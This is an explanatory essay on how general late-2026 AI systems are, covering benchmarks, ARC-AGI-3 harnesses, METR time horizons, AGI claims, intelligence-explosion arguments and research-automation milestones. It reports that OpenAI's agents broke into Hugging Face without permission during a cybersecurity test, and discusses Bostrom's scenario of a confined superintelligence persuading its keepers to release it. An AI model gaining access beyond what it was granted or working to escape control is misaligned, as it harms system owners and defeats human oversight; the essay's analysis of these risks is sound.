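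Researchers would need to look inside the models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends removing or replacing part of a model's internal activity to see whether an ability depends on it. Baherwani and colleagues did this for simple tasks such as copying a pattern, in models with at most 410 million parameters, a tiny fraction of GPT-3's size. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such research, nobody has found a general way to tell which changes in a model's behaviour reflect real changes in how it works.

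## Where the systems of late 2026 stand

Researchers cannot yet judge how general a model is from its inner workings, so they have to place the systems of late 2026 on the continuum by comparing what they do. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). The most detailed results are for a slightly older model, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. All three models have very uneven abilities. They can solve research-level mathematics problems, yet they often fail at ordinary work that would take a person an afternoon.

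### Scores on standard tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's launch announcement, compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and with rivals such as Claude Fable 5.1.

| Test | What it asks | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics problems with checkable answers | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Jobs on a desktop computer, using its ordinary programs | 72.6% | 65.7% | Not given |
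| AutomationBench | Routine business work in office software | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical jobs done by typing commands | 57.9% | 37.3% | 55.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert exam questions in many academic subjects | 57.2% | Not given | 65.0% |

The mathematics score leaves almost no room for improvement, and Astra has also contributed to new mathematics. For more than a decade, the best known result on small gaps between prime numbers was that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 246. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the figure to 240, and Astra helped lower it to 186.

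Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld includes credit for partly finished jobs, so it is not the percentage of jobs Astra completed. OpenAI also used only the jobs that work without an internet connection. On AutomationBench, Astra scored more than twice as high as Sol but still got less than half the marks.

Progress between the two OpenAI models was uneven. The score rose from 0.19 to 0.84 out of 1 on a test of reading printed music for string quartets, but only from 59.9% to 60.3% on LifeSciBench, a biology test. By OpenAI's own figures, Fable 5.1 did better than Astra on Humanity's Last Exam and on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

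The evidence on Fable 5.2 is more limited. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model, and judged it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", meaning tasks whose results can be checked. That judgement covers verifiable tasks in general, but METR based it mainly on information from Anthropic and on a single task, which involves training a small language model quickly on a limited budget.

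### Why the harness changed the ARC-AGI-3 score

ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to testing what Chollet meant by intelligence, because a model has to work out, without being told, what each action in a game does and what the goal is. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, both described in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The difference lies in what the model can remember. A game takes many separate requests to the model. Under the standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, called the provider adapter, also gives the model its hidden reasoning from earlier requests and condenses long conversations. Suppose Astra works out over twenty moves that a certain switch opens a gate two screens away, but leaves this out of its notes. Under the standard harness it has to discover the switch again, while with the adapter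 it still has the earlier reasoning.

Memory mattered far more than reasoning effort. Under the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% on its "low" effort setting and 62.7% on its highest. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% on every setting, including the one with no extra reasoning. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

An older model, Claude Opus 5, made a similar jump, from 30.16% to 99.95%, with Strands Agents, a toolkit for building harnesses, according to the toolkit's developers. They were promoting their own product and could fit their harness to the test, so the result is better evidence of how much of the test depends on managing memory than of how Opus 5 would perform in unfamiliar surroundings.

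ARC Prize, the organization that runs the test, now publishes scores from both the standard harness and the adapter. The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface, so its scores allow a fair comparison between companies. Scores with the adapter better reflect what customers get. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with Opus 5's original 30.16%, as a reader of OpenAI's table might, mixes the two kinds of score and greatly exaggerates the gap between the models.

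### What the models learn after training

ARC Prize also compared the number of actions Astra took with the number people took. It had first tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, and calculated the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

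The number of actions is better evidence of learning than the percentage of games solved, because it directly measures the experience that Chollet's formula counts. Once a leading model had understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as people, although ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after machines could solve the games. But this measure leaves out prior knowledge, the other half of the formula's denominator, and Astra's training gave it far more of that than any human player had.

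Astra's notes show how it learned. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, which controls moved them, and the order of its planned moves. In another harness that let it run code, it wrote programs for the game it was playing. For a maze with guards, it wrote one to find routes, then one for combat, then one to model the guards' patrols, and it checked its predictions against what happened.

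None of this changed the model's adjustable numbers. Astra learns within a job and keeps what it learns only if the harness saves it. OpenAI has extended this method in Codex, its coding product. When a session grew too long for older models to take in, they summarized it, and each summary could lose details such as why an earlier repair had failed. Astra can instead keep notes and search the full text of earlier parts of the session.

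Such notes are enough for recalling a grocery list but would help less with a skill that is hard to put into words. A person who practises for a month improves without writing anything down, whereas Astra can keep only what it can record and later find.

### METR's November update

As models improved, METR began to run out of tasks long enough to test them. Its update of 20 November 2026 (Kinniment et al.), whose title ends "and are getting harder to measure", therefore added longer and more open-ended tasks.

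Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, citing The Information for both figures. That doubling time means about a tenfold increase a year. It is close to Kwa's earlier estimate of three and a half months, so the trend has held on a new and harder set of tasks. However, the one-week figure is much less certain than the trend, because timing experts on week-long jobs is slow and expensive and most of the human times in the new set are therefore estimates.

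METR's headline horizons are for a 50% chance of success. In its earlier data, the 80% horizon was four to ten times shorter. If that ratio still holds, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of 4 to 10 hours.

The models did worst on tasks that need judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI that its researchers could use, and its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On the design task, Claude Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar", whereas every model was "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

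Training probably explains part of this pattern, since no program can check whether a research idea is worth pursuing and reward a model for it. But the new set contains few judgement tasks, and the judges were specialists deciding what they would use themselves. The design result would be more informative if we knew how many designs by people pass the same scoring. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

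### Real work

Hong reports that Epoch AI gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own staff's work, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. Epoch AI also runs the index on which those two models rank highest, so it had no obvious reason to make them look weak.

Some users are much more enthusiastic. Latent Space, a newsletter for software developers, used GPT-6 Astra heavily before its release and called it one of a new class of models that are "fully capable AI Engineers". Both verdicts may be accurate for the work each group had in mind, since software often comes with tests that show whether it works, while an editor has to judge whether a research report is good enough.

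OpenAI has published the most detailed figures, which cover tasks its researchers give to agents. An agent succeeded if it completed the task without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the success rates in the first two rows of the table below. The last two rows apply METR's curve to those rates, assuming typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two groups.

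| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this rough calculation, the length of task that agents finish half the time more than doubled in seven months, while the length they finish reliably hardly changed. That would explain why a user might see an agent do something remarkable one day and fail at something simple the next.

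The writer and investor Ramez Naam treats this gap as the main fact about current AI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares company data with horizons he estimates for the same models from METR's results and Epoch AI's index. At 80% reliability, his estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal reports the internal figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes for Google.

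Naam is right that test results greatly overstate how long these agents can be trusted with ordinary work. Even the cautious range of 4 to 10 hours is roughly 15 to 40 times longer than 16 minutes. The exact ratio is much less certain, because deriving an 80% horizon from OpenAI's published rates means extending the curve far below two hours. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks researchers delegated may have been impossible. If more than a fifth were, even a perfect agent could not reach 80%, however short the tasks. OpenAI's standard is also strict, since a task counts as a failure if a person corrects the agent even once.

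The trend may also reflect a change in the tasks researchers delegated. The mix was different in October than in March, and researchers may have become better at choosing work that suits an agent. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring the training of models but only 25% of jobs writing the code that runs finished models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). A company could therefore raise its average success rate just by delegating more monitoring.

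Researchers at OpenAI use agents heavily despite the failures. The Rundown AI puts median use in October at $2,400 per researcher per day at list prices, and Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some spend as much as $23,000. On average, each researcher's agents ran for a total of 5.7 eight-hour days every day. These figures measure activity more than results, and the researchers complained of poor judgement and "AI slop". But an agent that fails half the time can still be worth using if it takes little effort to start and its failures are easy to spot.

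In September, two months before it published these rates, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An employer who says a human intern can do a task normally means that the intern usually succeeds at it. The announcement does not specify how often the system succeeds, so it is compatible with a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours.

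How often an agent needs help also depends on when it asks. Astra can ask its user a question and keep working on the parts of the job that don't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, it makes a sensible assumption on minor points but waits on important ones. In Feng and colleagues' terms, it treats the user sometimes as a consultant and sometimes as an approver within the same job, so no single level of autonomy describes it.

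### The AGI claims of September 2026

Soon after the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, then said that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society points out that neither man defined AGI or said what would count as evidence for it. Both also lead companies that profit from excitement about AI.

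OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and on the available evidence Astra does not. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, and in October OpenAI's own agents finished fewer than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks unaided. Brockman may have had a looser standard in mind, in which case his announcement was not about AGI as the charter defines it.

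ARC Prize, whose test supplied some of the most impressive evidence, declined to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. It called the results a major milestone, but its games have fixed rules and a definite goal, while the real world is far more open-ended.

The AGI Society, a research organization, compared Astra's results with tests proposed over several decades and concluded that no test is generally accepted. For some of the older tests, such as Turing's imitation game, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Some of the others require a body. In the coffee test, named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine must enter an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee. OpenAI's launch results for Astra include no robot tests, and Moravec's paradox is a reason not to infer physical skill from high scores in mathematics.

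The Society also separates what OpenAI can do from what Astra can do. Within days of the claims, OpenAI published a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra then put it into a form a computer could check. Finding the proof shows how far AI has come, but it isn't evidence that Astra is general, because a different model found it.

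Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, answered Huang by pointing to ten tasks he had set earlier with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. They agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The tasks include writing a book of Pulitzer Prize quality and turning proofs written in ordinary mathematical language into a form a computer can check. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof is close to the second task, while hardly anyone can write a prize-quality book. A system could fail several of the ten tasks and still be as broadly capable as most people, so failing the test is weaker evidence against AGI than passing would be in favor of it.

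Others would have rejected the question of whether AGI had just arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI came with language models, years before Astra. Ben Goertzel prefers to say that some systems are more general than others, which leaves no moment of arrival. The 2007 definition he wrote with Pennachin is more demanding. It requires the ability to learn to solve new problems, as well as self-understanding and self-control. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score is good evidence of the first ability, at least within a game, but little evidence of self-understanding or self-control.

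### Redefining intelligence after each success

Supporters of the AGI claims can complain that sceptics set a harder test once systems pass the old one, as happened with chess and conversation. ARC has gone through three versions because researchers kept needing a more difficult one.

*How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years* (Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers have changed their answers to the question of what kind of thing intelligence is throughout the field's history. It adds that the human contribution has not shrunk as systems learned more, but has moved to places that the usual measurements miss. For example, the people who design the harness can raise a model's score by 37 points or more, but their contribution does not appear in the result.

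Emily Bender, a linguist, goes further in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and that McCarthy chose it partly to market a mixed bag of projects to a funder. If she is right, the field never had a single goal that could be moved. Her argument works well against the broad term, which covers protein folding, face recognition and chess programs. It is weaker against a single model that can attempt mathematics, office work and unfamiliar games, because the breadth belongs to the system itself and not just to the label.

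Changing a test after a machine passes it can be reasonable. Researchers once hoped that a machine would need broad intelligence to play chess well, and Deep Blue showed that it did not. Dropping chess as a test of intelligence was the right response to that evidence. Dropping a test only because a machine had passed it would be an evasion.

One way to distinguish the two is to look at what people said beforehand. ARC Prize warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a top score would not prove AGI, so its caution in September was consistent with its earlier position. It also acknowledged that it had wrongly predicted people would keep their advantage in efficiency. Marcus and Brundage likewise wrote down their tasks and a pass mark in advance. People can also make a definition easier to meet, as Brockman probably did when he announced success without applying OpenAI's written standard.

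### The models on the "Levels of AGI" grid

In their grid, Morris and colleagues rate a general system by the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. From level 2 upwards, they compare it with adults who have the relevant skill. The table shows roughly where the leading models fall on several kinds of task.

| Kind of task | Likely level | Reason | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics | 4 or 5 | Nearly full marks on FrontierMath Tier 4, and help with new results | Nobody has ranked the models against mathematicians on the same problems |
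| Unfamiliar games with fixed rules | At least 2 | Fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels | ARC Prize compares Astra only with the median, not with the best players |
| Software with checkable results | 2 or 3 | Some success on tasks that take a skilled person a week | Human times are mostly estimates, and reliability is low |
| Office work on a computer | 1 or 2 | 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 but 41.4% on AutomationBench | Neither score is a percentile among office workers |
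| Deciding what research to do | 1 | METR's staff found none of the models' test designs useful | There were few tasks, and the judges were demanding |

The rating in the top row is fairly certain, except for the choice between levels 4 and 5. The test is too easy for a model that gets almost everything right, so its score cannot show whether the model is better than nearly all mathematicians or all of them.

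The rating for office work is the most doubtful in the table. Without results from people doing the same jobs, a score of 41.4% is consistent with either level, because the test's designers may have chosen jobs that an average worker would also find hard. Epoch AI's test holds models to the standard of its own employees, who are presumably well above the median of adults who can do research, so a model could fall short of that standard and still reach level 2.

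In the general column, the leading models fit level 2, "Competent AGI", better than level 1, where Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT in 2023. These models are now at least competent at mathematics and much of programming, and probably at most short written work. Level 3 is hard to defend because it would require them to match the top tenth of skilled people at most cognitive tasks, including those that need judgement.

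So Huang's statement is defensible if "AGI" means level 2, where Morris and colleagues think most earlier definitions belong, but not if it means level 4, where they put the definition in OpenAI's charter.

Even a level 2 rating depends on how one counts tasks. Most mental tasks are short, such as answering a message, checking a bill or translating a paragraph, so a simple count favours the models. Weighting tasks by the time people spend on them would give far more importance to projects lasting days or weeks, where the models are least reliable, and level 1 might then fit better.

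## Human-level generality as a milestone for risk

Whether the leading models already match skilled adults at most tasks matters for safety only if something changes when a system reaches human-level generality. Many people who study AI risk expect changes in three areas.

- Harmful plans: A large fraud, for instance, takes technical work, money, and people to deceive or recruit. A system that can do only some of this needs human accomplices, who may refuse, make mistakes or talk. A system that matches people at everything could supply every step itself.
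- Labour: AI with narrower abilities than people makes workers more productive, as other technologies do. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?* (2026), argues that AI able to do almost everything a person can would be more like an expansion of the labour force, or even a new species. He thinks this could lead to explosive economic growth or to people losing power.
- Successors: Designing AI systems is itself a human job, so a system that matches people at everything could do that too, and perhaps build something better than itself.

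Arithmetic supports the point about harmful plans. The physicist Anthony Aguirre notes in Keep the Future Human's *At the threshold* (2025) that a 20-step task needs about 97% reliability at each step to succeed even half the time. If a system is that reliable at 19 of the steps but succeeds at the other only 10% of the time, its chance of completing the task is about 6%. Raising that one skill to 97% brings the chance to 54%. The danger could therefore rise suddenly when a system overcomes its last serious weakness, even if its abilities improve smoothly. But a much narrower system would also be dangerous in the hands of a person who could do the missing step.

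### From Good to Bostrom

The point about successors comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good thought somebody would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

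I. J. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer, quoted this passage in his 1993 essay *The coming technological singularity* but thought Good had not followed it to its most disturbing conclusion. Vinge wrote that such a machine would no more be a human tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

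Good's machine is far above human level, so his argument does not by itself make human level the point to plan for. That requires a further claim, that the step from human level to far beyond it is short. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, separated the stages:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. Soon afterwards, there will be AI more intelligent than any person.
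3. Soon after that, there will be AI as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse.

Chalmers supports the second stage by arguing that engineers can usually improve the methods they use to build AI. If they reach human level with a learning algorithm, they can probably make a better algorithm or train it for longer. The third stage is Good's argument, and Chalmers thinks its most crucial assumption is that each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a 10% gain led to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the total improvement would never exceed about 21%. The argument alone doesn't establish which pattern would hold. Chalmers also admits that the argument can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. Lewis raised the same difficulty about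 time horizons.

Bostrom (2003) argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that reaching human-level AI looked much harder than going from there to superintelligence, which might take days rather than years. A superintelligence could improve its own code and hardware, and anyone with enough computers could copy an artificial mind at almost no cost. He also thought that a general superintelligence would be able to make its own plans and might become powerful enough to defeat any attempt to stop it.

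The systems of 2026 only partly fit this picture. They passed human level at different skills over many years, so there was no single moment when a roughly human-level system appeared and the final step could begin. This history is evidence against a sudden arrival of human-level AI, but it does not show how fast progress would be once one system had matched people at everything, including AI research.

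Good wrote that human survival depended on building such a machine early. Bostrom argued in 2003 for building superintelligence as soon as possible, though with great care, because it could protect people from other dangers such as weapons based on nanotechnology. In a 2026 paper that judges the timing by the interests of existing people, Bostrom finds that under many assumptions the best course is to reach AGI capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

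### Where three properties meet

Aguirre reads AGI as "autonomous general intelligence" and argues that the greatest power and risk come from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence (competence at mental tasks). In his view, only people have all three so far.

AlphaZero was skilled and chose its own moves but was narrow, while GPT-3 was general but had little skill or autonomy. The tool-using agents of late 2026 have a good deal of skill, autonomy and generality, which is why they worry people more than either earlier system.

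Aguirre uses "autonomy" to mean independence of action, which he says requires abilities including planning, agency and self-direction. An agent that has to ask permission before running each command would therefore still have most of that autonomy.

This explains the danger better than generality alone, because it shows why a broadly knowledgeable system that only answers questions might be fairly safe. It also suggests that developers could build systems that are strong in two of the properties and weak in the third, such as Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI, which would understand the world but have no goals. But the overlap has no sharp boundary, so governments cannot use it to determine exactly when to act.

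### Slow adoption

In a May 2025 essay for their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that AGI is not a milestone because it marks no discontinuity in the properties of AI systems or in their effects on the world. They wrote that businesses and policymakers would have no reason to change their plans if a company announced AGI.

Their main reason is that technology affects the economy only as people adopt it. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread, because firms had to develop products, train staff and reorganize work. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%. Workers also move to tasks that machines do not yet do.

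Like Morris and colleagues, Kapoor and Narayanan object that OpenAI's definition of AGI depends on how people use a system. An AI system cannot fully replace a medical researcher, for example, unless people let it run large experiments on patients, which they shouldn't and won't. So nobody could show in a laboratory that a system met the definition.

This is a good objection to the claim that AGI would suddenly replace human labour. It is much less reassuring about deliberate harm or loss of control, which could follow from a single deployment. AI companies also don't have to wait for the rest of the economy before using their own systems for research, and OpenAI's researchers already rely heavily on agents. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, disputes the premise that advanced AI would spread slowly. The same group produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which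 AI transforms the world within a few years. One possible reply to Kapoor and Narayanan is that a system able to do any office job could also do much of the work of reorganizing an office.

In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay published in Asterisk in November 2025, the two camps agree that AI will broadly be a normal technology until "strong AGI". They still disagree about what would happen after that milestone.

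### Capability and power

Kapoor and Narayanan also distinguish a system's capability, or what it can do, from its power, or how far its surroundings let it change the world. They criticize a definition of "powerful AI" by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for mixing the two. Proving unsolved theorems is a capability, but ordering materials and directing experiments are powers that people can withhold. They therefore reject the idea that people cannot stay in control once AI passes a critical level of capability. They also expect companies to have strong business reasons to keep AI under supervision, which regulation can reinforce where necessary.

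Bostrom argued in 2003 that withholding power from a superintelligence might fail, because even one confined to a single computer could persuade its keepers to release it. He had only thin evidence for this, from an experiment in which a person played the machine.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. Nobody had granted them that access, so the incident is evidence that real systems can use their capabilities to gain power without permission. Kapoor and Narayanan could fairly answer that people had designed the environment badly and could design a better one. But the level of capability would still matter, because safety would depend on building environments that withstand increasingly capable systems.

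The break-in also supports a different objection to the AGI milestone, which is that serious harm can come earlier. OpenAI's agents still failed at many routine research tasks at the time, but they were skilled enough at hacking to break in. Human-level generality may still mark the point where a system could carry out almost any harmful plan, but a company that waited until then to take precautions would be too late to stop some of those plans.

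### Self-improvement without AGI

Kapoor and Narayanan doubted in 2025 that AGI would lead quickly to superintelligence. They wrote that AI already did a significant part of AI research, but that computing costs, the need for real-world data and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas would still limit progress. They conceded that they could be wrong and called for early warning systems. They also pointed out that a system could be AGI without being close to improving itself, or the reverse.

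Chalmers had reached a similar conclusion. He noted that a system well below human level overall could start the process if it could design a significantly better system, which could then do the same. The argument works without general intelligence, as long as a system has one ability, such as programming, that helps to create systems with more of that ability, and that ability is connected to others that people care about. This weakens the link between Good's argument and AGI, because the system that sets off an intelligence explosion might be good at little besides AI research.

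In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give this possibility more attention. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan to measure progress towards AI that automates AI research. They still doubt that such AI is close, because they see a growing gap between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents produced.

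They still argue that adoption will be slow. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, while clinical trials still take years. But they treat such bottlenecks as problems to investigate, and ask how drug testing could become faster. They also want a broad range of defences against danger, and consider society's ability to withstand harm the most neglected one. A government can start strengthening this ability without deciding what counts as AGI.

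### Arguments over the word

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2026 that people should stop using the term AGI. She compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud. From a distance, the term was useful for pointing towards systems much more general than a spam filter. Today's systems are inside the cloud, beyond some people's definitions and well short of others'. Because their abilities are so uneven, they could meet different definitions years apart.

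Toner suggests that anyone who predicts a sudden change should name the milestone that would cause it and explain why. The first two columns of the table below give her examples, and the last gives a rough judgement of how much each depends on human-level generality.

| Milestone | What might follow | Does it require human-level generality? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research | An intelligence explosion | Perhaps not, if research skills are enough |
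| AI as adaptable as people | Massive, permanent job loss | Yes, or something close to it |
| Self-sufficient AI, which needs no people for its energy or chips | AI could do without people | Probably, along with robots and factories |
| AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral concern | People would have to treat it very differently | Nobody knows |

These milestones could arrive in almost any order, and they call for different preparations. Job loss is a matter for employment policy, while self-sufficient AI would remove one of the main reasons a hostile system would need to keep people alive.

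In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) are harsher, arguing that companies benefit from a vague term that inspires awe and that promises of AGI help to justify public spending and limits on regulation. They cite a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to a system's ability to generate $100 billion in profit. That test could matter a great deal to the two companies, but it would provide almost no information about danger. Still, a claim can be true even if companies benefit from it, and Good made his argument without a product to sell.

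Todd defends the human level as a natural threshold because AI could then start to act as a labour force and research community of its own. He worries that calling today's systems AGI will make people complacent. If AGI is here and life is much the same, they may conclude it was never a big deal.

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, compares the dispute over whether AGI has arrived to a long drive on which the travellers argue more about their destination's borders as they get closer. On this view, the disagreement is a sign that AGI is near and no reason to doubt that it is real. In an interview with Tom Reed (2026), recorded in June, Irving said he expected superintelligence in roughly two to three years and a crucial "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence.

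Irving and Toner describe nearly the same situation but draw different lessons from it. Irving's comparison is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses the risk because nobody can define AGI. Toner's advice is better for someone writing a rule, who needs to know which boundary counts and gets no help with that from Irving's comparison.

### Transformative AI

Another way to avoid the problem is to define the milestone by its effects. Holden Karnofsky, who earlier argued for "tool" AI, used the term "transformative AI" for AI capable of causing social and economic change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The definition doesn't depend on how the system works or how many tasks it can do. AI that was superb at scientific research could qualify even if it was useless at most other jobs, while a system that matched people at everything might not qualify if it cost too much to run.

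Todd likes the term because it captures what matters most about AI, but he notes that it doesn't indicate which systems would be transformative. This problem is worse if, as Kapoor and Narayanan argue, a system's effects depend on how people adopt and use it, because then nobody can be sure when it is released whether it will transform anything. The term therefore describes well what governments should prepare for, but they could not use it to decide when a particular model needs stricter safeguards.

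### When forecasters expect AGI

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June, reports a survey of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It can outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
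- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The institute asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median answer was 80% in both groups. Asked when this would happen if it did, the experts gave a median year of 2050 and the superforecasters 2047. The experts put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance on 2065 or earlier.

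People often quote 2050 without the condition. If we include the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance by the late 2050s. These figures are rough because they combine the medians of separate questions.

The milestone is also very demanding. It would be delayed if the best professionals stayed ahead of AI in a single office occupation, even if AI had already automated most research. And the question was about when a majority of the panel would agree that it had been reached, which could be years after the event if Irving is right that disputes grow as the milestone gets closer.

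Some evidence suggests that the panel underestimated the pace of progress. When the survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon METR had measured was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. But METR's tasks are mostly software work, so fast progress on them is only weak evidence about other office jobs.

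Experts in the same survey also estimated how large AI's effects on society would be by 2040. On average, they gave a 24% chance to effects comparable to those of a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture, and 11% to effects comparable to the rise of humans. Together, these give a 35% chance of change on at least the scale of agriculture, while their other answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The 35% is based on averages and the 20% on medians, so the gap is not exact. Even so, the experts seem to think AI could transform society before it meets the institute's definition of AGI.

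## Specific abilities as milestones for risk

If AI could transform society before it matched people at every job, human-level generality would come too late to be a useful warning. Some researchers therefore look for narrower abilities that could lead to disaster. Four candidates are the abilities to automate AI research, survive without people, combine planning with an understanding of power, and give practical help with weapons and cyberattacks.

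### Degrees of AI research automation

AI research automation means AI systems doing the work of designing, building and testing better AI systems. It comes in degrees, since a researcher who asks a chatbot to fix a bug has already automated a little of the work. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, distinguishes the degrees by imagining that everyone in a field suddenly stops working. Her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, names three points:

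- Adequacy: Machines could make some progress without people, however slowly.
- Parity: Losing the AI systems would slow the field down more than losing the people.
- Supremacy: The field would produce more without people than with them.

Farming has not even reached adequacy. Tractors and harvesters greatly increase what a farmer can grow, but if nobody could work the land, the machines would sit idle and there would be no harvest. Chess has already reached supremacy, because a person working with a strong program can do no better than accept all its moves.

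Cotra applies these points to AI research and to AI production, which covers the chips, factories, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI systems.

| Milestone | What it means | When Cotra expects it |
|---|---|---|
| Research adequacy | AI agents could advance AI research a little with no researchers | Within a couple of years, if it has not happened already |
| Research parity | Research would suffer more from losing the AI than from losing the researchers | Perhaps a couple of years later |
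| Research supremacy | Research would go faster without the researchers | Within another year |
| Production adequacy | Machines could keep up some production with no workers | After research supremacy, once AI runs enough factories and robots |
| Production parity | Production would suffer more from losing the AI than from losing the workers | Later, as automation spreads |
| Production supremacy | Production would go faster without the workers | Last |

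The dates are guesses, and it would be hard to tell when agents reached research adequacy. Cotra thinks agents would probably get hopelessly stuck within weeks if they replaced every researcher today. But nobody has tried this, and no company would hand over its research to agents that could barely do it.

The AI Futures Project uses a narrower milestone than research adequacy, the "automated coder", an AI that could do all the coding at a leading AI company and so replace its programmers. The company might still need people to decide what to research. Either milestone could come first. An automated coder might fall short of research adequacy if it can't tell which experiments matter. A huge number of agents that code too badly to replace any programmer might still reach research adequacy by making slow progress.

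### How better AI could speed up research

Good argued that better machines would design better machines, leading to an intelligence explosion. A simple model shows when this would accelerate progress. It assumes that AI systems do all the research and that their software efficiency, the useful work they get from a given computer, keeps improving. Whenever efficiency doubles, the same computers can do twice as much AI labour.

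The returns to research, *r*, are the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much research as the one before, but the AI workforce is twice as large. The time for each doubling, compared with the last, is therefore

$$\frac{t_{n+1}}{t_n} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}$$

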